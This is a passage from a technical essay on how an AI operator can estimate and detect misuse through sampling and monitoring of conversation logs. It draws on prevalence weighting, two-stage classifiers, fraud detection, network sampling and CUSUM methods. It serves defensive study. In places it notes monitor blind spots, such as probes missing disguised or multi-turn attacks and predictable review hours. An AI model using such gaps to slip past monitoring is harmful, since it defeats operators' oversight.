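estimated prevalence = (sum of *vⱼyⱼ*/*dⱼ*) / (sum of *vⱼ*/*dⱼ*), over the draws.

At the production settings, the draw chance *dⱼ* is proportional to *vⱼ*(*rⱼ* + *ε*), so the views cancel and each draw has a weight proportional to 1/(*rⱼ* + *ε*). An item with a risk score of 0.9 has a weight of about 1.1, and one with a score of 0.01 has a weight of about 100.

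Such unequal counts make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The *effective sample size* expresses the loss. If the draws have counts *c*, it is

effective sample size = (sum of *c*)² / (sum of *c*²).

A hundred equally weighted draws have an effective sample size of 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one draw dominates the result.

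In three policy areas at Pinterest, weighting by risk as well as views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. In a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, raising the exponent *b* from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At *b* = 4, one sampled item in five was a violation, but the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the draws and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *b* = 1.

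Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that had become much worse at separating violating items from harmless ones. The interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. The effective sample size hardly changed because it reflects only the spread of the counts, so Pinterest also tracks how many violations each sample contains.

### When the labels are wrong

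Weights correct for an uneven draw but not for mistakes in labelling. With *p* for the true prevalence, *s* for the labeller's sensitivity and *q* for its false positive rate, the rate it measures is

measured rate = *sp* + *q*(1 − *p*).

Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy with a true prevalence of 0.1% and a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 go to violating content. At a sensitivity of 90%, the labeller flags 900 of these, but it also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless views. About half of the measured violations are therefore false, and the measured rate of 0.19% is nearly twice the true one. Lower sensitivity distorts the estimate much less. Even missing every violation would understate prevalence by only 100%, whereas the relative overstatement from false positives grows without limit as violations become rarer.

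If the operator knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for *p*. The result is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from epidemiology:

*p* = (measured rate − *q*) / (*s* − *q*).

Here it gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, the true prevalence. But the operator has to estimate *q* by checking items known to be harmless, and any error in that estimate carries over to the corrected prevalence. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. Because the labeller may make more mistakes on risky or popular items, Pinterest estimates the labeller's error rates on a subsample of the same weighted draw.

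The correction is too imprecise to be useful at the rates likely for AI misuse. On the fictitious service, with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the same labeller would measure about 101 in 100,000. Checking 100,000 harmless conversations would estimate *q* with a standard error of about 10 in 100,000, so the corrected prevalence could easily come out negative. To reduce that error to a tenth of the true rate, the operator would have to check about a billion harmless conversations.

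Weighting magnifies false positives most in the unflagged stratum. A labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly mark two of the 2,000 unflagged conversations sampled each day. Each error would count as 4,975 cases, so together they would add nearly 10,000 to an estimate that should be 100. The remedy is again a second, independent check of every positive, which would add about 50 reviews a day in the stratified example.

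### From public posts to private conversations

Pinterest's formulas need some changes before an operator can use them on AI logs. A single label on a popular post covers thousands of views, but a conversation usually has one user, so *vⱼ* is 1 and the weight reduces to the risk score plus the floor.

On Pinterest, views also measure how many people saw harmful content, but the victims of a hacking campaign never see the conversation that produced it. The AI operator has to decide whether to measure prevalence as a share of conversations, accounts or something else. Campaign A is 300 cases if the operator counts conversations and one case if it counts accounts. Weighting the sample cannot convert the number of misuse conversations into the number of campaigns.

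Another difference is that Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement and takes no action against content or users because of them, whereas an AI operator that found Campaign B in its sample would want to close the accounts. Pinterest also samples public content without user identities. To find Campaign B, a person or program would have to read private conversations, including randomly chosen ones that nobody had reason to suspect.

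### Two-stage classifiers in production

AI companies already use the two-phase idea to save computation, though mostly for blocking rather than measurement. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only escalates exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute and doesn't refuse them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic developed its current version from a single classifier that judged each reply together with the request that led to it. Anthropic then put a smaller model in front, which uses about a third as much compute as the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller model uses about 0.33 units on every exchange, and the main classifier adds an average of 0.10 because it sees only 10% of exchanges. The total is about 0.43 units per exchange, more than three-quarters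 of it from the smaller model.

Any further reduction in computation therefore had to come from the first stage. Anthropic replaced the small model there with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers a language model computes internally while it writes its answer. The language model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate model needs 8 billion.

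| Anthropic system | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate checks of input and output | 100% | 0.019 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 |
| Small model, then main classifier | 28% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then main classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 |

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the fictitious service would have 550,000 escalations and 5,000 final flags a day, and reviewers could read every flagged exchange. But the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so flags for fraud or hacking would add to that total.

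Google DeepMind tested a similar arrangement for cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The system accepts the probe's verdict when its score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost, though the error bars are wide. That error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it is a poor guide to sensitivity, and the separate results are more informative.

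| Test traffic | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories to avoid detection, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

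The probe does about as well on plain attacks as the model that uses much more compute, but it misses about twice as many gradual or disguised attacks. Any attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the second stage.

This cut-off is a serious defect for measurement. An exchange below the threshold has no chance of a closer look, so its weight would be 1 divided by 0, and no correction can recover what such exchanges contain.

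### Learning only from flags

The same cut-off leads to the main objection to screening. If reviewers see only what the screen flags, and the operator uses their verdicts to improve the screen, it gets better only at detecting the kinds of misuse it already flags. Reviewers never see a new kind of misuse that the screen misses, so the operator has no examples of it to use in improving the next version.

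*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, studies this loop using more than 75 million online card transactions. In the system it describes, a classifier ranks each day's payments, and investigators check about 100 of the riskiest cards by calling the cardholders. The investigators' findings become training data for the classifier. All other transactions stay unlabelled until a customer disputes them or enough time passes for the bank to assume they were genuine.

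A classifier trained only on the investigators' findings put more fraud in its top 100 than one trained only on the older, delayed labels. But it was by far the worst at ranking all transactions, because its training data contained hardly any ordinary ones. The researchers tried to correct this with inverse-probability weights, but performance got worse. They explain that the transactions most likely to be fraud were also the most likely to be selected, so the weights reduced the influence of the examples that mattered for precise alerts. Weighting did help when they instead drew the training transactions at random from those above €500.

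This result does not contradict Pinterest's, because Dal Pozzolo and colleagues were training a classifier to produce precise alerts, while Pinterest estimates a rate. Pinterest also samples at random with known probabilities, whereas reviewing only the 100 riskiest cards leaves the card ranked 101st with no chance of review.

Banks eventually get labels for fraud that their classifiers missed, because victims complain, but AI companies mostly lack such reports. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that the bank blocks only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but most within a week to ten days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got their best alerts by averaging the outputs of two classifiers, one trained on investigators' findings and the other on the delayed labels. A person harmed by AI misuse usually doesn't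 know which company's model was involved, so much of the traffic never gets a delayed label. If an AI company assumed that unreported traffic was harmless, as banks do with unreported transactions, it would train its next screen to ignore the misuse that the current one misses.

### A reserved random share

The usual reply to the objection is to reserve part of the review budget for conversations chosen at random, whether or not the screen flagged them. In the stratified example, the 2,000 reviews of unflagged conversations serve this purpose.

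There is evidence that reserving such a share weakens detection. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) replayed 12 million card transactions over 60 days, with 100 reviews a day. Using five of the 100 reviews on random transactions made the detector significantly worse than using all of them on the riskiest. Adding 1,000 random transactions a day to the training data, and assuming without checking that they were genuine, worked better and raised precision among the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. At a fraud rate of about 0.2%, around two of each 1,000 labels would be wrong. But because this method assumes that unreviewed traffic is harmless, it can't reveal a new kind of fraud.

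The experiment was also a poor test of what random reviews are for. Five random transactions a day would be expected to include less than one fraud in 60 days, and the experiment judged success mainly by precision among the top alerts. Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier work in which random sampling was better at detecting changes far from the cases a classifier is unsure about.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues raise a more practical problem, that fraud investigators would ignore requests to check transactions that are probably genuine. A language model reviewing traffic will read whatever the operator assigns it, so this problem carries over to AI misuse detection only where people do the review.

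On the fictitious service, 2,000 random reviews a day are of little use for finding the five misuse conversations that the screen misses, but they can reveal a large blind spot. If a new kind of misuse made up 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations, about two would appear in each day's sample. If 30 days passed without a single case, we could use the rule of three to infer a rate below 1 in 20,000, or about 500 unflagged misuse conversations a day, provided that reviewers would recognise the new kind.

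Even that limit describes only the past month. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that no record of past reviews can by itself put an upper limit on the current risk in cases whose true status is still unknown. The proof compares two worlds with identical records. In one, all of today's unreviewed cases are harmless, and in the other all are fraudulent. Any rule based on the record must make the same decision in both, so it can't guarantee a low risk in both. The operator has to add an assumption about how fast the risk can change.

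Deng's method quantifies this assumption. It calculates an upper limit on the fraud rate from random audits, then adds an allowance for each day of the audits' average age to cover any rise in risk since the audits. In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited low-risk payments were fraudulent, and the audits were 15.21 days old on average. The statistical upper limit was 1.906%, just below the permitted 2%. If the risk could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the limit would become 2.058%, and the payments would have to go back to manual review.

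Auditing more cases at random can reduce the total review work, because better evidence lets the operator leave more cases unreviewed. In Deng's simulations on e-commerce data, with a permitted fraud rate of 2%, staff had to review 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at a rate of 10%, and 37.6% at a rate of 30%. But to show that misuse among unflagged conversations is below 1 in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 random reviews that found no misuse, before any allowance for the age of those reviews.

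## Does looking more often catch short bursts?

Campaign A lasts six hours, and an operator might try to catch it by looking more often. This can mean three different changes. The operator can raise the sampling fraction and read more conversations. It can keep the number of reviews the same but spread them differently over time, for example by taking all the reviewed conversations from a single hour. Or it can shorten the checking interval, so reviewers read the same conversations sooner.

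Checking more often does not add conversations to the sample. An operator that reads 20,000 random conversations every midnight has a 45% chance of reading at least one from Campaign A. If it instead reads about 833 random conversations every hour, the chance stays at 45%, but reviewers may find the campaign while it is still going on.

### The parts of detection delay

Detection delay is the sum of three waits:

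delay = wait for a sampled conversation + wait for the next check + review time.

If a campaign produces *r* conversations an hour and reviewers recognise a share *s* of those they read, the average wait for a sampled conversation that they recognise is 1/(*rfs*). For Campaign A, with a sampling fraction *f* of 0.2% and perfect reviewers, this is 1/(50 × 0.002), or 10 hours. The campaign lasts six hours, so the sample misses it more often than not. When the sample includes any of it, the first sampled conversation comes on average 2.7 hours after the campaign starts.

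The wait for the next check averages half the checking interval and can last the full interval. Review time runs from opening the conversation to closing the account. The table assumes that review takes an hour and that any one conversation is enough to recognise the campaign.

| Checking interval | Average wait for the next check | Chance of finding Campaign A at all | Chance of stopping it before it ends |
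|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 45% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 45% | 18% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45% | 36% |
| None (continuous) | 0 | 45% | 39% |

Checking hourly instead of daily makes a large difference, but checking continuously adds very little more. With hourly checks, most of the delay comes from waiting for one of the campaign's conversations to be sampled. Doubling the number of reviews while keeping hourly checks would raise the chance of stopping the campaign from 36% to 59%.

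A good screen nearly removes the wait before one of a campaign's conversations is sampled. If the screen flags 95% of Campaign A's conversations and reviewers use all their review capacity on flagged traffic, about 19 of the campaign's conversations reach them each hour, the first after about three minutes. The checking interval and the review time then account for almost all of the delay.

A schedule can limit the delay only for misuse that the monitor recognises. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent system for faulty output every day at 06:30. This limits the delay to 24 hours for any fault the program recognises, whereas people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier faults. But the program raised no alarms in 12 days of live operation, so the paper has no measured delays, and the 24-hour limit follows only from the schedule.

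The time needed to review an alarm can matter as much as the sampling schedule. *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection and Evaluation* (Brauckhoff, 2010) reports that resolving an alarm about unusual network traffic typically took an hour. Brauckhoff cut this to a few minutes with a method that picks out the connections most likely to have set off the alarm and summarises what they have in common.

### Spreading or concentrating the sample

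Suppose the operator spends all 20,000 of the day's reviews on one hour, chosen at random. That hour has about 417,000 conversations, so each has a 4.8% chance of review. There is a 1 in 4 chance that the hour is one of Campaign A's six hours, each of which contains 50 of the campaign's conversations. If it is, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 1 − 0.952⁵⁰, or 91%. Multiplying this by the 1 in 4 chance of choosing one of those hours gives a 23% chance of detection, about half the chance when the reviews are spread over the day.

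The comparison changes if reviewers need several pieces to recognise the campaign.

| Conversations needed to recognise the campaign | Reviews spread over the day | Reviews in one random hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 17% |
| 3 | 2% | 11% |

Both plans collect an average of 0.6 pieces of the campaign. The spread sample usually contains none or one. The concentrated sample contains none on three days out of four and an average of 2.4 on the other days. Those pieces all come from the same hour, which makes it easier to notice that they belong together.

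The better plan therefore depends on how much a reviewer needs to see. A request for help stealing passwords may reveal the campaign by itself, and a reviewer who finds one suspicious conversation from Campaign A can also open the rest of the account. In these cases, spreading the reviews is better. If each conversation looks like routine engineering work and only a combination is suspicious, concentrating the reviews is better, though an 11% chance is still poor.

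Sampling several shorter periods doesn't combine the advantages. If the operator reads 5,000 conversations from one hour in every six, one of the sampled hours always falls within the campaign. But each conversation in that hour has only a 1.2% chance of review, so the chance of finding one piece returns to 45%, and the chance of finding three returns to 2%. Concentrating the sample helps only when the gaps between sampled periods are long enough to miss the whole burst on some days. It makes almost no difference for Campaign B, because every hour contains about two of its conversations.

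These figures assume even traffic through the day, a burst that falls within one day, and reviewers who can find some sign of misuse in every conversation of the campaign. They also assume that the chosen hour lies wholly inside or wholly outside the burst. If the hour could start at any moment and partly overlap the burst, the chance of sampling at least one piece would be about 24%, and of sampling three or more about 10%. The hour must also be unpredictable, since anyone who knew that reviewers always read traffic from 9 to 10 a.m. could work at another time.

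### What sampling hides in network traffic

Internet providers have long faced the same choice. Data crosses a network in small units called packets, and the packets of one connection form a *flow*, much as messages form a conversation. Routers on busy links often keep only a sample of packets, which providers use to look for attacks.

Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006), in *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, measured what such samples lose. They used 17 hours of complete packet records from a major American backbone link, including known denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. A detector that looks for sudden changes in the number of new flows found 21 surges in the complete data. The researchers then thinned the data in four ways, adjusted so that each kept the same number of flows, and ran the detector again.

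| Sampling method | Surges found at 1 in 10 packets (37% of flows) | At 1 in 100 packets (8% of flows) | At 1 in 1,000 packets (1.5% of flows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random packets | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Random whole flows | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| "Smart sampling", which favours large flows | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sample-and-hold", which follows a flow once it has sampled one of its packets | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the surges consisted of many small flows. Smart sampling and sample-and-hold mostly missed these because they are designed to measure the largest flows accurately. Sampling whole flows at random worked best because small and large flows had the same chance of being selected. However, this method needs the most computing resources, since the router has to sort every packet into a flow before any flows are selected, and the researchers considered it too demanding for wide use.

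Even a fair sample hides surges, because random selection adds noise. If the number of new flows per second has average *λ* and variance *σ*², and the router keeps each flow with probability *p*, Mai and colleagues approximate the variance of the sampled count as

variance after sampling = *p*²*σ*² + *λp*(1 − *p*).

The second term is noise from sampling. Suppose a link averages 4,000 new flows a second with a standard deviation of 400, and an attack adds 2,000. In the full data, the attack is 5 standard deviations above the average. At 1% sampling, the attack adds 20 flows to an average of 40 with a standard deviation of about 7.5, so it is only 2.7 standard deviations above the average. At 0.1%, it is about 1 standard deviation above and looks like ordinary variation. In the real data, sampling noise made up almost 80% of the variance at the lowest rate.

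The study treats the 21 surges in the full data as the ground truth but does not establish what caused each one. It therefore shows how much sampling weakens this detector, not how many attacks the detector would catch. None of the sampled versions produced a false alarm.

Sampling did create false alarms in a second experiment, which covered port scans, where an intruder tries many addresses or entry points to find a weak one. One of the detectors treats a flow with a single opening packet as a failed connection and looks for sources with many failures. It found 79.6% of the known scanners in the full data. At 1 packet in 10 it found about 81%, but false alarms tripled because random packet sampling had cut ordinary connections down to one packet, making them look like failures. At 1 packet in 500 it found only 45.6% of the scanners. When whole flows were sampled instead, its success fell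 by only 15% over the same range and false alarms stayed very low.

AI operators can avoid this distortion by sampling whole conversations. A single message taken from a long exchange can look harmful or harmless when the rest of the exchange would show otherwise. Sparse samples also slow detection. A second scan detector groups traffic into time periods before analyzing it, and sparser samples required longer periods for the best results.

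Later work supports the finding about small flows. *Investigating the Effect of Traffic Sampling on Machine Learning Based Network Intrusion* found that machine-learning detectors were likely to miss short malicious flows even when 1 packet in 10 or 1 in 100 was sampled.

Some signs of an attack survive heavy sampling. In 2006, Brauckhoff and colleagues tested several detectors on traffic containing the Blaster worm, a program that spread itself from computer to computer. *Evaluating the Impact of Traffic Sampling on AATAC's DDoS Detection* summarises the results: sampling packets harmed detectors that count flows more than those that count packets, while a detector based on *entropy*, a measure of how evenly traffic is distributed (for example, over addresses), worked well at any sampling rate. A worm that contacts huge numbers of addresses changes this distribution, and a random sample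 roughly preserves the change. Campaign A would not noticeably change the distribution of the service's traffic as a whole, because its 50 conversations an hour are about 1 in 8,000 of the total.

### How often to sample wastewater

Health authorities measure viruses in sewage to notice outbreaks early. Each sample costs money, so researchers have tested how many samples are needed. Verhoeve, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid identification of COVID wastewater surges in the absence of case data*, used nearly four years of almost daily samples from one treatment plant serving about 50,000 people. They kept one to six samples a week and applied thousands of rules for recognising a surge. Each rule required the average of the last few samples to rise several times in a row. They then compared the surges each rule found with those in the full data. The table gives averages for the 100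 best rules at each sampling frequency.

| Samples a week | Days to identify a surge | Mismatch with the full data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7 | 3,260 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 2,275 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 1,949 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 2,230 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 2,921 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 8,108 |

Taking more samples made detection faster, but taking more than three a week made it less accurate. The differences in accuracy between two and five samples a week were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that frequent samples may pick up more of the noise in sewage, or that the drop in accuracy is specific to this plant.

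The study's design probably explains part of the poor result at six samples a week. The rules counted samples rather than days, so more frequent sampling meant they covered a shorter period, which made it harder to distinguish a real rise from a chance one. The study also had only 480 rules to choose from at six samples a week, compared with 9,095 at three, so the "best 100" included many mediocre ones. One of the 480 still made the overall top ten. The best rule used two samples a week and took 10.6 days on average, but it missed the rise that came with the BA.1 variant in December 2021.

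The study also shows why the spread of the sample and the checking interval are separate settings. The plant took samples on most days, but laboratory staff collected them only once a week. The delays in the table leave out the wait for collection, which could have been up to a week in live use. That is longer than the 3.8-day delay that six samples a week were supposed to achieve.

Other studies also support taking about three samples a week. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effective Sampling Strategies for Wastewater Surveillance*, subsampled daily data from 12 sites in Hong Kong and 38 in Shenzhen. When they kept one sample a week, the result closely followed the citywide trend for only four of the seven possible sampling days (57%). *Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater* concludes that detecting the start of a seasonal wave probably takes at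 least three samples a week, while tracking a wave near its peak may take slightly fewer.

The number three does not apply to AI logs, because a COVID wave lasts weeks and Campaign A lasts hours. Each wastewater sample also mixes material from the whole population served, so any sample taken during a surge contains traces of it, but most random samples of conversations from the fictitious service contain nothing from Campaign A. The closest equivalent to a wastewater sample is a total over all traffic, such as the number of conversations the screen flags in an hour.

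### How frequent checks multiply false alarms

If the screen runs once on each conversation, the number of false flags is the same whether reviewers open the queue hourly or daily. More frequent checks produce more false alarms when each check is a new test, such as when the operator compares the latest number of flags with its usual level.

Factories run such tests with *control charts*, which typically raise an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average. According to an article in Circuits Assembly, an electronics manufacturing magazine, a check has a 99.73% chance of raising no alarm when nothing is wrong, so 0.27% of these checks produce a false alarm. A daily check would produce about one false alarm a year, an hourly check about 24, and a check every minute about 1,400.

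This calculation assumes that the measurements are independent and follow a bell curve. According to the article, measurements taken close together tend to resemble each other, which causes too many false alarms. AI traffic would have the same problem, since a busy hour usually follows another busy hour.

Wider limits reduce the false alarms but also miss smaller bursts. To get only one false alarm a year from hourly checks, the operator would have to set the limits at about 3.9 standard deviations. The fictitious screen raises about 2,090 flags an hour, with a standard deviation of about 46 from chance alone. An alarm would therefore require nearly 180 extra flags, and Campaign A adds about 48. Cumulative detectors, which add up small excesses from one check to the next, are better suited to increases of this size.

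### The pace of real intrusions

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows how little time a monitor may have. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole login tokens over about 34 hours. At another software company, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another case, they went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

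Suppose an intruder works for three hours at Campaign A's pace. With hourly checks and an hour of review, an operator relying on its random sample would have a 14% chance of stopping the intrusion before it ended. If the screen flagged the conversations and reviewers looked at flagged traffic first, the same schedule would usually let the operator act within about two hours, before the intrusion ended. With daily checks, even the good screen would let the operator act in time in only about 8% of cases.

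Offline monitoring that misses the first theft can still prevent later harm. Another group in the report attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. If the attacks were evenly spaced, an operator that closed the accounts after a day would be too late for seven or eight companies but could protect the rest. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, and a lone political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

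These cases are not typical, and the report's times start only when the intruders first got into a victim's systems. Preparation with Claude may have begun earlier, which would give a monitor more time.

### When only real-time checks can help

Offline monitoring can prevent a harm only if the harm takes longer than the three waits combined. No checking interval is short enough when a single reply contains everything the user needs, such as working instructions for a weapon, or when an attack finishes within the review time. An operator could skip the review and suspend accounts automatically, but with a screen like the fictitious one, nearly all suspended users would be harmless.

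Real-time checks avoid these waits but delay the user. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's reply in sentence-sized pieces while the model is writing it. If a reply has *M* pieces and each check takes *D* seconds, pausing for every check adds *MD* seconds. For an average reply of 16 pieces and a check of 36 milliseconds, that is about 0.6 seconds. The system can also check one piece while the model writes the next, and the added delay is then

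(*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − time to write one piece) + *D*.

A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 0.2 seconds to write a ten-token piece, so each check finishes before the next piece is ready. Only the last check delays the user, by 36 milliseconds.

Sixteen checks also give each harmless reply 16 chances of a false alarm. If each check had a false positive rate of 0.1% and the errors were independent, the system would wrongly stop 1.6% of harmless replies. The increase would be smaller in practice, because a check that accepts one sentence will probably accept a similar one.

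A monitor that judges every message can also flag a conversation too early. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, most monitors with a 10% auditing budget flagged between 78% and 96% of harmful tasks that a user had split into steps. But they scored only 0.14 to 0.50 out of 1 for flagging within the part of the conversation where the harm occurred, almost entirely because they flagged earlier. The researchers inspected 21 of these early flags and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that in one case nothing up to the flag was harmful.

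An operator trying to prevent an attack may welcome a warning during the preparation, but the benchmark also includes conversations that begin the same way and end with the agent refusing the harmful request. When told to judge the agent's actions, most of the models tested as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harm became apparent. Blocking these conversations would not have prevented an attack, because the agent never carried out the request.

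## How far back should a monitor look?

Campaign C adds two conversations a week to the logs for half a year. One day's traffic usually contains none of them, however often the operator reviews it. A longer window collects more of a slow campaign but also more ordinary traffic, and the variation in that traffic can still hide the campaign.

### The best window is as long as the campaign

Suppose an operator counts flagged conversations on one narrow subject, such as attacks on industrial control systems, and averages 100 a day. If the flags are independent of each other, the count follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance equals the average, so the daily count has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. Suppose a campaign then adds 10 flags a day for 30 days.

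In general, let *λ* be the ordinary number of flags a day, and let a campaign add *a* flags a day for *L* days. A window of *W* days that ends on the campaign's last day has

excess in standard deviations = *a* × min(*W*, *L*) / √(*λW*).

The excess is largest when the window is as long as the campaign (*W* = *L*). While the window is shorter than the campaign, lengthening it adds campaign flags faster than noise, and the excess grows in proportion to √*W*. Once the window is longer than the campaign, extra days add only noise, and the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*.

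| Window | Extra flags | Standard deviation of ordinary flags | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 7 days | 70 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 30 days | 300 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 90 days | 300 | 95 | 3.2 |
| 180 days | 300 | 134 | 2.2 |

A window four times too long or four times too short halves the excess, so a rough match is good enough.

The operator would rather detect the campaign before its last day, though. On day *t* of the campaign, the best window is *t* days long and the average excess is √*t* standard deviations. With a nine-day window, the average excess reaches three standard deviations on day 9. A 30-day window still holds mostly earlier traffic that day, and doesn't reach three standard deviations until day 17.

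No window length will reveal a small campaign if the count is too broad. If the screen flags 95% of Campaign C, it raises 49 flags in 26 weeks, against about 9 million ordinary flags with a standard deviation of about 3,000. Even in a count limited to a single subject with 100 ordinary flags a day, Campaign C would be only 0.4 standard deviations above normal over the same period, so finding it requires evidence kept for each account. Campaign B would be easy to find in the narrower count if all its flags fell under that subject, because its 285 flags in a week would be nearly 11 standard deviations above normal.

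### Adding up small excesses

An operator doesn't know in advance how long a campaign will last. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a window by adding up each day's excess over a reference value *r* and starting again from zero whenever the total would become negative:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − *r*).

Here *xₜ* is the count on day *t*. The reference value *r* usually lies halfway between the normal average and the level the operator wants to detect, so it is 105 in this example. The operator raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold *h*. On any day, *S* equals the largest excess over *r* in any window ending that day, so the method in effect tries every window while storing one number.

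An *exponentially weighted moving average* also needs only one stored number. It mixes each new count with the previous average:

*Eₜ* = *αxₜ* + (1 − *α*)*Eₜ₋₁*.

With *α* = 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and the day before's 12.8%. The weighted average still has a typical length, but older days lose weight gradually instead of being dropped all at once. It is about as noisy as a plain average over (2 − *α*)/*α* = 9 days, so its standard deviation is about a third of a single day's, and an alarm limit three standard deviations above the mean is 110.

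In the invented run below, a campaign begins on day 3, and the CUSUM threshold is 50.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 104 | 97 | 112 | 108 | 118 | 103 | 115 | 111 | 120 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 31 | 37 | 52 |
| Weighted average | 100.8 | 100.0 | 102.4 | 103.5 | 106.4 | 105.7 | 107.6 | 108.3 | 110.6 |

Both methods raise an alarm on day 9, although no single day came near 130, the three-standard-deviation limit for one day's count.

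The threshold sets the trade between false alarms and delay. A standard approximation for counts that follow a bell curve gives these averages for the CUSUM:

| Threshold *h* | Time between false alarms | Time to detect 10 extra flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 119 days | 6.4 days |
| 40 | 338 days | 8.3 days |
| 50 | 938 days | 10.3 days |
| 60 | 2,573 days | 12.3 days |

Each step of 10 adds two days of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. A test that checks each day separately, with one false alarm in 938 days, would take an average of 52 days to detect the same increase and would miss a 30-day campaign more than half the time.

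A CUSUM helps less with Campaign A. Even in a window that exactly matched the campaign's six hours, the number of flags from the screen across the whole service would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above normal. An hourly CUSUM set to give one false alarm a year would usually miss the campaign.

### Scanning every window

A *scan statistic* tests many windows openly and then corrects for having tried so many. The version developed by the statistician Martin Kulldorff compares the count *c* inside a window with the count *e* that would be expected there if nothing unusual had happened. With *C* flags in the whole period, the score for a window where *c* exceeds *e* is the likelihood ratio

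(*c*/*e*)ᶜ × ((*C* − *c*)/(*C* − *e*))^(*C* − *c*).

Suppose the operator has 180 days of counts totaling 18,300 flags, with the 30-day campaign at the end. The last 30 days contain 3,300 flags, compared with 3,050 if the flags were spread evenly. The natural logarithm of the score is 12.0 for this window, 2.4 for the last seven days and 2.5 for the last 90. The scan therefore detects the campaign and shows roughly when it began.

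The more windows a monitor tests, the more likely one of them is to score high by chance. For a false alarm probability of 1 in 1,000, a single window needs an excess of about 3.1 standard deviations. With 180 windows, that threshold rises to at most 4.4 under the simplest correction. The example campaign reaches 5.5 in its best window, which is still above the threshold, so scanning hurts detection less than wrongly choosing a single window of one day or 180 days.

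Scans can also search for clusters in part of the population. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, proposed a method that needs only case numbers, not the size of the population at risk. It moves a cylinder over the map. The base of the cylinder covers an area, and its height covers a number of days. The expected count inside comes from the totals:

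expected count = (area's total × total for those days) / overall total.

On an AI service, the "areas" could be subjects, products or countries. If one country has 300 of the month's 3,000 flags, and the last week has 720 flags across all countries, the expected count for that country and week is 300 × 720 / 3,000 = 72. An actual count of 105 gives a likelihood ratio of about 900.

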